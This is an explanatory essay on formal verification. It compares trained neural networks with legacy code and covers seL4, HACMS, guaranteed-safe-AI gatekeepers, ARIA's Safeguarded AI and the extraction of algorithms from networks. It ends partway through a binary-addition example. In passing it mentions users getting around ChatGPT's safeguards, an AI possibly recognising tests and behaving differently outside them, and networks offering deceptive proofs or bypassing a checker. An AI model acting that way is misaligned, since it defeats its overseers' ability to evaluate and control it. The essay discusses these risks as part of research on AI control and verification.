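# Trained neural networks as unverifiable legacy code

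## Why existing software is hard to prove correct, and how trained networks compare

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated property for every input the statement covers. Testing shows only how a system behaves on the inputs someone tried, and most software in use has only been tested. Programmers have patched it for years, often without a precise statement of what it should do. Verification researchers call such software legacy code, meaning that it is already in use and was not written with proof in mind. Proving properties of a system like this after it has been built is called post hoc verification.

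Trained neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image recognition, look like an extreme case of legacy code. People write a short program that defines the network's structure and trains it, but the network's behavior depends on its weights, a very large table of numbers that nobody wrote and that training sets. If the resemblance is real, anyone who wants guarantees about a network can learn from long experience with old software, much of which has been discouraging.

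### Specifications, invariants and machine-checked proofs

*seL4*, a 2009 paper on an operating-system kernel of the same name, shows the gap between testing and proof with one line of C. If x is less than y, the line divides x by y; otherwise it divides y by x. A tester who tries x = 4, y = 2 and then x = 8, y = 16 has run every instruction and taken every branch without an error. The line still divides by zero when x = 0 and y = −1, and when x = −1 and y = 0. Any competent tester would find those inputs in this example, but nobody can be sure of finding every such input in a program of ten thousand lines.

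Proving a program correct requires a specification, a precise statement of what the program must or must not do. *Lessons Learned From Microkernel Verification* (Baumann, Beckert and colleagues, 2012) gives an example for a function that returns the smallest number in an array *a* of length *n*. The caller must guarantee that *n* is greater than zero and that the array occupies memory the program may use. The function then guarantees that its result *r* satisfies *r* ≤ *a*[*i*] for every position *i* and *r* = *a*[*i*] for at least one. Without the second guarantee, a function that always returned some enormous negative number could meet the specification.

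Leaving out a condition like that is easy. Gernot Heiser, one of the people behind the seL4 kernel, uses sorting as an example in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025). Suppose the specification requires a list of integers in ascending order, as long as the input. A function that ignores the input's values and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on, up to the required length, meets this specification. Requiring every number in the output to occur in the input rules this function out, but still allows one that turns [1, 0, 1] into [0, 0, 1]. The specification must also require each number to occur equally often in both lists, a condition Heiser stated in words because he worried he would get the formal version wrong. A valid proof that a function meets either of the weaker specifications would not establish that it sorts.

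A proof that code meets its specification relies on invariants, which are statements that stay true throughout the program's run. For example, a kernel keeps its waiting tasks in a queue in which each entry points to its neighbours, and a natural invariant is that every backward pointer leads to the right entry. Proving this requires checking the whole kernel, not just the few functions that handle the queue, because any other function that writes to memory might corrupt a pointer by accident.

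People write proofs of this size inside a theorem prover, a program that accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic. The seL4 team used Isabelle/HOL. An error in the prover could in principle let a bad proof through, but the part that checks proofs is small, and the *seL4* paper puts an independent replacement at a few hundred lines of code. The weak points are the assumptions (for example, that the hardware works) and the specification. A proof can establish that a program matches its specification, but no prover can establish that the specification describes the system people wanted, because what they wanted was never defined formally.

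### seL4: a kernel and its proof, written together

seL4 is a microkernel, the stripped-down core of an operating system. It runs with full control of the hardware, so a single bug in it can do any amount of damage. It comprises about 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code, and the original proof covers 7,500 of the C lines. The theorem is that everything the C code can do is something the specification permits.

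The team proved this in two stages, one linking an abstract specification to an executable specification and the other linking the executable specification to the C code. The abstract specification describes what each operation does, and the executable specification describes how. For example, the abstract specification lets the scheduler choose any task that is ready to run, while the executable specification uses priorities and queues to determine the choice. To link two layers, the team defined a relation between their states. They then showed that for every step the lower layer can take from a related state, the upper layer can take a step that keeps the two states related. The lower layer therefore can't do anything the upper layer rules out.

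*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) reports that building the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years and proving it correct took 20.5. About nine of the 20.5 went into tools and libraries that other projects can reuse, and eleven into proofs about seL4 itself. Gerwin Klein gives a total of about 25 person-years in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, but that figure includes exploratory work and models the team later dropped. The proof runs to 200,000 lines, which Trustworthy Systems, the research group responsible for the kernel, describes as a stack of paper half a metre high. Heiser points out that software generated some of it and that people wrote 165,000 lines.

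Linking the abstract specification to the executable one took eight person-years. Establishing invariants took 80% of that effort, and comparing the two layers took the rest.

All of this was for a kernel that its designers had planned from the start to make easier to prove correct. They wrote a prototype in Haskell, which forces programmers to make side effects explicit, and then translated it by hand into C. They limited the top-level global state to five arrays, two integers and four pointers. Most system calls first check their arguments without changing anything and then carry out an operation that cannot fail, so nobody had to prove that the kernel can undo a half-finished operation. Interrupts stay off except at a few chosen points. The C programmers also avoided some common language features, including `goto` statements and calls through function pointers.

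The team could also change the code whenever the proof ran into difficulty. The first stage led to some 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. About half fixed bugs or related design flaws. The rest made the proof easier, and the *seL4* paper calls this freedom essential to finishing on time. A later feature changed less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions throughout the kernel, and redoing the proof took about a person-year.

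### Code that nobody wrote for proof

Proving software correct is even harder when the code can't be changed. Beckert, Bormer and Grahl describe the difficulties in *Deductive Verification of Legacy Code* (2016), using two systems that other people had written. PikeOS is a commercial microkernel for embedded systems, including avionics. sElect, from the University of Trier, is an electronic voting system written in Java. Its server collects votes and publishes only the totals, and the aim was to prove that it leaks nothing about individual votes.

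Neither system was badly written. PikeOS had passed avionics safety evaluations, and its developers had preferred simple, maintainable code to clever code. The verification team still had to work with the existing code, because customers were already using it. The code also kept changing. According to Baumann and colleagues, the team at first copied every change into the version they were proving, lost time doing so, and eventually froze their copy. A proof about the frozen copy does not automatically cover the shipped product.

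Beckert and colleagues name three obstacles, the first of which is the specification. Someone who arrives after the code is written has to work out what each function is for from manuals and source code, which a person writing the code and specification together would already know. The PikeOS manual, for example, describes a call that gives a task a new priority and returns the old one. It leaves out that the system can interrupt the call halfway and that another task may change the priority in the meantime, so the "old" value may not be the one the caller expects. The source code contains the full behaviour, but a specification copied from it can also copy its mistakes.

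Proving software correct also takes a lot of writing. Across the projects that Beckert and colleagues cite, the specification or proof text is between three and almost eleven times as long as the code, though the projects counted in different units. For part of the PikeOS memory manager, the ratio was five to one. The wording of a specification matters too. A function that computes the whole-number square root *r* of *x* can be specified by the condition *r*² ≤ *x* < (*r* + 1)², or by the condition that every non-negative number up to *r* has a square no greater than *x* and every number above *r* has a square greater than *x*. The two conditions are equivalent, but one may be far more useful to the prover than the other when it verifies code that calls the function. Baumann and colleagues concluded that specification, more than proving, had become the real bottleneck for large systems.

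Poor modularity is the next obstacle. Verifiers cope with large programs by proving one piece at a time, relying only on the stated contracts of the other pieces. In the PikeOS kernel, each function is short and simple, but many functions work together on the same data structures. An engineer therefore has to consider several functions at once to find the right contract for one, and revising that contract can mean revising others. Programmers often divide code in ways that don't suit a proof, and engineers can't restructure legacy code much.

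A rough calculation by Heiser shows how much proof effort modularity could save. He cites a 2015 finding by Matichuk and colleagues that the length of a proof grows with the square of the size of the statement it proves. If a specification has size *S*, the effort is then proportional to *S*². Splitting the system into *k* independent parts of equal size reduces this to *k* × (*S*/*k*)², or *S*²/*k*, so ten such parts would take a tenth of the effort. Heiser calls the argument vastly oversimplified, since real parts are unequal and someone must also prove that they fit together. He adds that seL4 cannot be divided in this way, because almost everything in it connects to everything else. So entanglement is not limited to old code. The seL4 team had to prove invariants to deal with it, but they could at least decide how much of it to allow.

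The last obstacle is code that a prover cannot verify without a person's help. Some of the sElect proofs ran to more than 200,000 steps, with some formulas each filling several screens. When a proof attempt fails, the cause may be a bug in the program, a missing annotation or a proof search that went the wrong way, and an engineer has to work out which.

The function that reports the election result in sElect is a good example of how harmless such code can look, since a student could read it in a minute. If the result is not ready, the function returns null. Otherwise it creates a new array, copies each candidate's total into it in a loop, and passes the array to a second function, which builds one line of text per candidate and converts the text into bytes.

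Every part of it adds work for a verifier. The null value needs only its own case in the specification. The copy allocates new memory and uses a loop, which needs an invariant, even though the resulting array is identical to one the program already has. The text is the most serious problem, because Beckert and colleagues say that reasoning about strings makes verification extremely difficult, even with a tool that supports it. Their own version is one line that returns the original array if the result is ready and null otherwise. They kept the null to avoid straying too far from the original design.

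The one-line version is easier to prove correct partly because it deliberately does less. It returns numbers where the original returned text, so a proof covers the count and leaves the formatting to be handled separately.

### Four remedies, and the case against starting again

Beckert and colleagues recommend breaking the job into "concerns", each pairing a piece of the program with the part of the specification it has to meet. They suggest four ways to handle a concern, usually over many rounds.

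One way to make existing software easier to prove correct is to decompose it. In the voting system sElect, the code that counts votes also calls a logger, which records events and so changes the state of the program. Proving that the logger does not affect the count would have taken a lot of work. The team instead used program slicing, an automatic analysis that keeps only the statements able to affect a chosen result, and proved the property for the remaining code. The argument therefore rests partly on the slicing being correct, which the proof does not establish.

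Another approach is abstraction, which means replacing a detail with something simpler and showing separately that the real code fits. For example, the sorting method Quicksort picks one element as a pivot and arranges the others around it. If a proof works for a pivot chosen at random, the main argument doesn't have to consider the program's actual rule for picking one.

Substitution goes further and replaces the old version with a new one. Nobody then has to show that the two match, but every finished proof that relied on the old version has to be rechecked. The one-line vote count would be a substitution if it went into the product. As a prototype it is an abstraction, so someone still has to show that it matches the original.

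Whatever cannot be simplified further goes to local verification. This term covers full interactive proof, but also automatic checkers, ordinary testing, runtime checks, and even adding the unresolved point to the list of assumptions. A legacy system that has been through this process may therefore rest on a mixture of proof and weaker evidence, and it takes some care to identify which parts have been proved.

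The seL4 team got good results by starting from scratch. Beckert and colleagues accept that this may well take less effort than verifying existing code if the goal is to prove the complete behaviour of a whole system, but they still think it is rarely the best option, for three reasons. The new code has to be as fast and as maintainable as the old. The old documentation and the developers' knowledge of the old code lose most of their value. And a complete proof is often unnecessary, because people usually care about only a few critical parts or one property, such as the absence of leaks. Beckert and colleagues add that users come to trust a system through long use and testing, and that a proof does not simply replace that trust.

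The first two reasons are largely about how much work is required, and they date from a time when people did nearly all the programming and proving. AI systems that write proofs for existing libraries may change that amount. The point about needing only one property does not depend on who does the work.

### One property of code that millions already use

Pascal Cuoq had made the same point more cheerfully a few years earlier in *The case for formal verification of existing software* (2013), a reply to an essay on formal verification by Perry Metzger. He agreed that verified software written from scratch is useful, but said a verifier can also choose a component that millions of people already use and prove something about it.

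Cuoq's component was PolarSSL, an implementation of the protocol that protects web traffic, and so a constant target for attackers. He wanted to show that it was free of undefined behaviour, not that it did everything it should. Undefined behaviour means operations that have no defined meaning in C, such as reading past the end of an array. He also checked which inputs each cryptographic function depended on and compared the results with what he expected. He put the effort at one person-month using Frama-C, a tool for analysing C programs. The result would compile with the same compilers and run on the same devices as before, so users would get verified software without noticing.

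One person-month is far less than twenty person-years, but Cuoq proved a narrower property. A program with no undefined behaviour can still compute the wrong answer, and he claimed his result only for an identified pattern of use. The method can be applied more widely as a result. He also avoided most of the difficulty with specifications, because the C standard already defines undefined behaviour and nobody has to reconstruct what the original programmers intended. Verifying software after it has been written looks much more practical when a specification is already available.

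### What training leaves behind

People wrote the instructions in PikeOS and PolarSSL, whereas a trained network's behaviour comes from weights set by an optimisation procedure. Andrej Karpathy's 2017 essay *Software 2.0* describes this difference. To train a network, a person specifies a goal, typically a set of example inputs with the desired outputs, and writes the network's architecture, which is a rough skeleton of the program. The optimisation procedure then gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to the goal.

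The code that people write to produce a trained network can be very short. Julio's *Demystifying AI* describes MicroGPT, which Karpathy published in February 2026 as a single file of about 200 lines that trains and runs a small language model. His fuller system, nanochat, has around 8,000 lines including a web interface, about the size of seL4. Willison reports that nanochat produces a model with some 561 million parameters (roughly, weights).

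Making a model larger mostly adds parameters to the table. Willison (2023) relays a calculation that the 70 billion parameters of Llama 70B fill 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, which it called the largest with downloadable weights (AsiaOne, *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*, 2026). At two bytes each, those parameters would fill 5.6 terabytes. The company released the weights later that month (Xinhua, *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models*, 2026), so anyone can download, run and adapt the complete table without knowing what it does.

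In some respects a network is simpler than a C program. Its core does little more than multiply matrices and set negative numbers to zero. *Software 2.0* observes that a typical network performs the same amount of arithmetic on every pass and allocates no memory as it runs, which rules out whole classes of bugs that the seL4 team had to exclude by proof. But correct arithmetic is only a modest guarantee, because everything of interest depends on the numbers that go into it.

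Chris Olah, who studies how neural networks compute their answers, compares a network's weights to a compiled program. Programmers write source code, and a compiler turns it into a binary, the machine instructions that the computer runs. Someone who has only the binary can try to reverse engineer it. In Olah's 2022 note, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, the weights correspond to the binary, the architecture to the processor that runs it, and the activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it handles an input) to the program's memory. In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Olah adds that training produces the weights directly from an objective, so there was never any source code. He suspects that a real network is harder to reverse engineer than the Linux kernel would be for someone who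 knew nothing about the kernel.

Karpathy draws the analogy a little differently, treating the dataset and architecture as source code that training compiles into the binary. On either account, a verifier has no text that sets out, step by step, how the network gets from input to output, whereas a verifier of PikeOS had such a text for that system.

Each of the three obstacles in legacy code supposedly has a counterpart in trained networks. For the specification, a speaker on the podcast Building Better Systems gives the example of a network that has to spot every car in a scene. Engineers express that requirement only implicitly, through pictures with boxes drawn around the cars and a cost function that scores the network's errors.

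On modularity, *Software 2.0* lists as an advantage that two separately trained networks can be joined and trained further as one, so the boundary between them disappears. Inside a single network, Olah reports that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. He explains that the network represents more features than it has neurons and so has to overlap them, which he calls superposition. Such a neuron, like a PikeOS function, is not a self-contained part.

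Human help is needed because a weight means little by itself. It connects two units, and only someone who knows what both units respond to can tell what the connection is for. In one image network, Olah shows a unit that detects a dog's head feeding another that detects a head with a neck, and knowing this makes sense of the weights between them. Working out what units respond to takes patience, and he and his colleagues wrote two papers on the units that detect curves alone.

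| Obstacle | In legacy code | Supposed counterpart in a trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Specification written afterwards | Engineers reconstruct the purpose from manuals and source code | The goal is only implicit in training data and a cost function |
| Poor modularity | Many functions work on the same data, so contracts depend on one another | Features overlap in the same neurons, and joint training blurs the boundaries between parts |
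| Constant human help | Engineers supply invariants and steer the prover | Researchers work out what each unit responds to before the weights make sense |

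## First view: build provable systems around the network

The obstacles that trained networks seem to share with legacy code all arise when someone tries to prove something about the network itself. One group of researchers would instead leave the network unproved, treat its outputs as untrusted, and prove properties of the software and hardware that decide which outputs take effect. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and several specialists in formal verification, gave this family of proposals its name.

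### What the guarantee consists of

The case for guaranteed safe AI starts from the limits of testing. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its public release. Tests can support numerical estimates, but these hold only while conditions stay the same. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but other drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they know them better. Dalrymple and colleagues also worry that a system could recognise tests and behave differently outside them.

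They want developers of dangerous AI to have to show that the risk is low enough, as developers of aircraft and nuclear plants already do. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee, which requires three components. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable, in terms of that model. The verifier establishes that the system, or a particular output, meets the specification if the world model is right. The result may be a proof or an upper bound on the probability of failure.

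Proofs about ordinary software often don't need a world model, because they only relate a program's inputs to its outputs. For example, a verifier can prove that a program never sends a pump a setting above 5. To prove that a tank never overflows, it also needs a description of the pump, the tank and the water coming in.

The model only has to describe what the specification depends on. It can allow a set of possible behaviours for each person instead of predicting exactly what they will do. The verifier must then show that the specification holds for all of these behaviours, so the wider the set, the fewer actions the verifier can approve.

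Engineers already write such models by hand for aircraft controllers. For more complex environments, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems write the model as a readable program and human experts audit it. They rank a trained simulator that nobody can inspect near the bottom of their scale of world models, because relying on it would replace one unexplained network with another.

Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complicated to model. They say that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. They also argue that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible. This last argument is weaker than the others because the AI's own model might be as hard to read as the rest of the network,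 and the framework needs one that people can check.

Specifications also range from none at all to a complete account of everything people want. People disagree about whether anyone can define a word like "harm" precisely enough, so the framework's supporters often start with narrower properties.

The verifier's scale runs from Level 0 to Level 10. Several levels involve fuzzing, in which an automated tool feeds a system many inputs and uses the responses to choose new ones.

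| Level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Runs improvised tests |
| 2 | Runs a standard set of tests, so that people can compare systems |
| 3 | Fills test templates with random content to cover more cases |
| 4 | Fuzzes the system, looking only at inputs and outputs |
| 5 | Fuzzes the system while also looking at its internal states |
| 6 | Samples in a way that would cover every possible input if it ran forever |
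| 7 | Does the same, but searches first where trouble is most likely |
| 8 | Also calculates how much remains uncovered after a limited time |
| 9 | Gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | Does the same with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Only Levels 8 to 10 give strong guarantees. The important step is from Level 7 to Level 8. An engineer who stops a Level 7 search after a week knows that it would eventually have covered everything, but not how much it has covered so far. At Level 8, the engineer can quantify what is left.

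Dalrymple and colleagues say that Level 9 is enough for a formal proof, even though Level 10 sounds like the ideal. People don't have to read the proof if they can trust the small program that checks it.

### Designing systems so that they can be proved

Critics of formal verification often bring up the halting problem. No program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop, and many other questions about what programs do have no general solution either. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the framework, answers that nobody needs to verify arbitrary software, because engineers can design systems so that proofs about them are possible. The seL4 kernel supports this, since its designers planned for the proof from the start.

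The argument works for systems that people design, but nobody designs a network's weights. Omohundro largely concedes this. *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) sets out a programme of verified software and hardware. In the discussion that followed, Omohundro said that trying to bound the behaviour of complex networks such as transformers, the type behind today's language models, might not be fruitful. He has since said that he doesn't expect direct proofs about them to be practical.

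He illustrated the problem with a verifier that knows only that *x* lies between 0 and 1 and has to bound *x* − *x*. If it treats the two occurrences of *x* as independent, it gets a range of −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. Errors like this can accumulate over the many steps of a large network until the bound is too loose to be useful. Verifiers can track how quantities depend on one another, but this soon takes a lot of computation.

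Omohundro therefore puts a gatekeeper between the network and the world. The network's internal computation is unrestricted, but it must supply a proof that each action it proposes meets the safety specification. A trusted checker lets the action through only if the proof is valid. In the discussion of *Provably Safe AI*, he wrote that an AI that can't produce such a proof "has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting". The network can also propose a program or a simple controller and prove that it is safe, which avoids the need for a new proof at every moment.

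This arrangement relies on proofs usually being much harder to find than to check. The network searches for a proof, and the checker rejects any invalid one, whether it comes from error or deception. People therefore don't have to trust the network, but they still have to trust the checker, the world model, the specification and whatever stops the network from bypassing the checker.

Modelling the world may also be easier than understanding the network. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a good strategy for playing it. They accept that this won't be true everywhere, and that in some fields it may be easier to extract a readable strategy from the network and prove properties of that strategy.

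A well-chosen specification can make the gatekeeper's job easier still. Omohundro discusses machines that synthesise DNA, which an AI might use to make a pathogen. Proving that a new sequence is harmless would require a model of human biology. He proposes instead that a biosafety board list the permitted sequences, so that the gatekeeper only has to check that a requested sequence is on the list. The board still has to make the difficult judgement of which sequences are safe, and the machine can't make any sequence the board hasn't considered.

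### A water tank with a limit

A simple controller shows how the parts fit together. Suppose a network operates the drain of a tank in which the water must never rise above 10 metres. Once a minute, the network chooses how far to open the drain. The world model is a single equation:

*h*′ = *h* + *w* − *u*

Here *h* is the current level and *h*′ the level a minute later. The inflow raises the water by *w*, which engineers have found to be between 0 and 0.3 metres a minute. The drain lowers it by *u*, which the network can set anywhere from 0 to 0.5 metres. The specification is that *h* ≤ 10 at the end of every minute.

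With the water at 9.8 metres, the network proposes *u* = 0.2. Its proof is that the greatest possible inflow would bring the level to 9.8 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 9.9. The gatekeeper checks this and sets the drain. If the network had proposed *u* = 0.05, the worst case would have been 10.05, and no valid proof would exist. The gatekeeper would then hand control to a backup controller that opens the drain fully, leaving the water no higher than 9.6 metres.

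The guarantee also extends beyond a single minute. From any level up to 10 metres, the backup brings the water to at most 10 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 9.8 metres. A safe action is therefore always available, and *h* ≤ 10 is an invariant whether or not the gatekeeper accepts the network's proposals. The proof does not depend on the network's weights, so it would still hold if the network were badly trained or an attacker had replaced it.

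The guarantee would not hold if a burst pipe raised the water by 0.6 metres a minute, because the world model rules that out. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend watching for signs that the model is wrong and keeping a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. They also show how doubts about the model weaken the guarantee. If the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, an action plan proved safe in the model is safe in reality over *n* steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one-minute steps and an ε of one in a million, this lower bound is about 99.9% for a day but 59% for a year. Partly for this reason, they suggest approving a system for a limited period and then verifying it again.

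Few useful tasks are as simple as draining a tank. One participant in the discussion of *Provably Safe AI* thought that requiring proofs for every potentially dangerous use would almost certainly make AI "cripplingly uncompetitive", even after a massive effort to improve verification. Dalrymple and colleagues expect verification to take less effort over time, because once people have good specifications and methods, each new AI system should be easy to check against them. That seems plausible for a tank or a power grid, where the same model can serve for years. It seems less plausible for a general assistant that gets a different task every few minutes, because each task may need a new model and specification.

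Zac Hatfield-Dodds turned down an offer to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. He supports the research but thinks none of the proposed approaches guarantees safety, because safety also depends on the people and institutions around a system. He offered to bet against one of the projects in *Provably Safe AI*, a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. One of the framework's co-authors staked $1,000 against his $10,000 that a formally verified design, with at least three physical copies, would exist by the end of 2026. The co-author later put the chance below 10%, because no relevant project had started in the previous six months. A lock is much simpler than most of what a gatekeeper would have to model.

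### HACMS: old aircraft software on a proved kernel

Gatekeepers for powerful AI are still mostly proposals, but engineers have already put untrusted software behind formally verified barriers in real aircraft. They did this in HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, who managed the work, describe it in *The HACMS program* (2017). The seL4 researchers who took part describe it in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*.

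The programme experimented on a small open-source quadcopter, then applied the results to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself or carry a pilot. First, a red team of professional attackers had six weeks with the original vehicles and full access to their source code. They connected to the quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. They also got far enough into the helicopter's systems that they could have crashed it or sent it anywhere.

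The researchers first rebuilt much of the quadcopter's software in programming languages that rule out whole classes of memory errors. In another six-week exercise, a red team failed to break into the new software. But few owners of an existing system can replace nearly all of its code. For the next phase, the researchers included an unverified camera application running on Linux to represent the old software that most real systems contain.

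Boeing's engineers, most of whom were not verification specialists, converted the helicopter's mission computer in stages. This computer handles communication with the ground station and navigation by camera, while a separate one flies the aircraft. The engineers first put the original mission software, one large Linux application, inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer) running on seL4. This added no security, but it allowed them to split the software into parts and run each in its own compartment, with only limited communication between them. They then rewrote the most sensitive parts, including the code for encryption and communication with the ground, to run directly on seL4. The camera software, which everyone expected to have vulnerabilities, stayed in its Linux virtual machine.

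The barrier between compartments comes from a theorem about seL4. A component can modify only the data that the system's access policy allows, and it can never acquire more authority than the policy gives it. Linux could remain unproved because the theorem holds for any program in the compartment, including one an attacker has written.

The red team then received administrator rights inside the Linux compartment, so they could run any code they wanted there. In six weeks they failed to escape the compartment or disrupt the vehicle's operation. When they attacked the quadcopter from inside during a flight, they destroyed the camera application, but everything needed for flying kept working. In February 2017 the helicopter flew with a safety pilot on board while malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. The attack compromised some subsystems, but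 the aircraft flew its course and the pilot never touched the controls.

Isolation did not make the camera software itself safer. An attacker who controlled it could still send false data to the component that manages the mission, so that component had to check what it received. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the rewritten components were robust against crashes but had not been proved to behave correctly, and an informal argument linked the theorems about seL4 to the security of the whole aircraft. The programme excluded physical attacks and assumed that the hardware worked. Six weeks of failed attacks are good evidence of security, but they do not prove it.

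HACMS later added something closer to a gatekeeper, a geofence that overrides the other software if the aircraft is about to leave a permitted area. The researchers proved that the helicopter's geofence code met its specification and used seL4 to protect it from tampering. In the final demonstration, neither malware from a maintenance worker nor a camera module infected before delivery could make the helicopter leave its zone. Like the limit on the water tank, staying inside the zone is one precise property that holds whatever the untrusted software does.

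The precedent is strongest where an AI has a job that the rest of the system can do without. The helicopter could keep flying without its camera software, so isolating that software was enough. If a network is flying the aircraft, its commands have to reach the controls, and something has to check them. A geofence can stop the network from leaving the area, but not from flying into a hill inside it. Preventing that requires another specification and a model of the terrain, and each further danger adds more requirements. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* similarly acknowledges that isolation brings less and less benefit when a property depends on the behavior of large trusted components.

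Fisher and colleagues also drew a lesson about legacy code from the verification projects they reviewed: "Don't verify existing code artefacts". They argued that engineers should write new code and its proof together, and only for the parts on which security depends. HACMS could keep old software in service because nobody tried to prove anything about it.

### ARIA's attempt to build a gatekeeper

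The largest funded attempt to apply these ideas to AI is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. It began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. ARIA originally planned to use advanced AI and human experts to build a gatekeeper for other AI systems. The gatekeeper would contain a world model, safety specifications, and machine-learning components that propose actions and generate the guarantees. One part of the programme would develop the mathematical tools, another would develop the machine learning, and a third would test the results in areas such as energy grids and supply chains.

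ARIA planned to give one organisation £18 million for the machine learning, and applications closed on 1 October 2025. It never awarded the grant. Dalrymple explained the decision that November in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Each new leading model over the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought that many of the abilities the grant was meant to produce would soon arrive anyway. He already thought it more likely than not that he would choose none of the applicants. When he told colleagues this, ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't simply stop, and they did. ARIA put the £18 million into the tools instead.

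ARIA then dropped its planned second round of funding for physical applications such as energy grids. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA explains that the programme had hoped to demonstrate a way of deploying AI that was much less risky than offering a general-purpose chatbot. This relied on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which ARIA now regards as false. That is a problem for the gatekeeper idea, because a gatekeeper only restrains an AI if the operator installs one, and anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without one.

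Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a new programme thesis in May 2026. The original plan was to build international agreement that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann judges that this agreement is now less likely to come in time. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI by using AI to produce verified software, hardware and infrastructure, starting with cybersecurity. She cites HACMS as evidence that this can work. Kathleen Fisher, who started HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive.

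The first large step is a £20 million call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), which opened on 20 May. ARIA plans to fund three to six teams to build important security software with machine-checked proofs, using AI to write much of the proof. The teams will work in eight-week cycles: six weeks to build and verify a component, one for an independent red team to attack it, and one to review the results and choose a new target. The teams don't need to trust the AI, because a small checker examines the proofs it writes. ARIA includes the red team because a specification may be incomplete and attackers may do things that nobody thought to model.

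None of this refutes the technical argument for gatekeepers. Ammann's thesis still lists, as a later application, automated systems whose main controller, monitor and backup together provide a guarantee, much like the water tank. ARIA changed course because AI advanced quickly and agreement on gatekeepers looked unlikely, not because someone had built one and it failed. But the programme ended its main machine-learning effort before anyone could show that a gatekeeper works for a powerful general-purpose network. Its new targets are mostly conventional software, whose behaviour is easier to specify than the effects of an AI's actions on the world.

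## Second view: rewrite what the network learned as provable code

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro have proposed using neural networks to discover algorithms and knowledge, then deploying conventional software that does the same job and comes with a proof. Nobody would have to verify the network, because it would never be deployed. A gatekeeper, by contrast, lets an untrusted network keep running and checks its output.

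### Networks for learning, programs for use

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that "the black box helps for learning, not for execution." Networks are so good at learning because a small change to a weight usually makes a small change to the output, which lets a training procedure calculate which way to adjust each weight. Nothing like this works for a Python program, and a search through all possible programs soon has too many candidates to check. Once training is over, however, the network is only one way of organising a large parallel computation, and other software can run on the same chips.

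They therefore expect no loss of performance when verified code replaces a network. Their evidence is thin. They cite a finding that networks do worse than older methods at basic tasks such as low-dimensional interpolation. They also say that learned translators, image generators and chatbots outperform anything people know how to code, so nobody has a conventional program to compare with the networks in those fields.

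The deployed software would be proof-carrying code, a program that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification. Tegmark and Omohundro want powerful hardware to run nothing else. People would keep control of the specification. AI could write the program and the proof but not the proof checker, which can be as short as 300 lines of Python.

One way to get such a program is to have an AI write it directly, together with its proof. Human scientists do something similar when they write down a formula for how objects fall, even though nobody can read the formula off their neurons. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that an AI may need to be at least as generally intelligent as people before it can turn all its own knowledge into code, and some researchers think that would be too late.

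The alternative is to recover the algorithm from the weights, using mechanistic interpretability (working out how a network computes its answers). A second AI with full access to the network would do most of this work. In a December 2023 talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark presented this as the fallback if an AI can't write the program itself. Goldhaber and Omohundro's programme has the same name as the talk.

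### Reading addition out of a network

Tegmark's example in the talk was addition, and a paper he co-authored, *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024), gives the details. The team trained a recurrent network, which reads its input step by step and keeps a running state, to add two ten-digit binary numbers. At each step the network receives one digit from each number, starting with the ones place, and outputs one digit of the sum.

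Its state consisted of just two numbers. When the researchers plotted 10,000 of these states, the points fell into four tight clusters. Four clusters can encode two bits, which turned out to be the output digit and the carry. A small table could then describe everything the network did, and the researchers' software searched for the shortest formulas that reproduced the table. For input digits *c* and *d* and an incoming carry *b*, it found:

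*output* = *b* XOR *c* XOR *d*

*new carry* = 1 if *b* + *c* + *d* > 1, otherwise 0

The XOR of three bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. This is the method children learn at school, in binary. Adding 3 (011) and 1 (001) gives 4 (100):

| Place | Digits | Carry in | Output | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Twos | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
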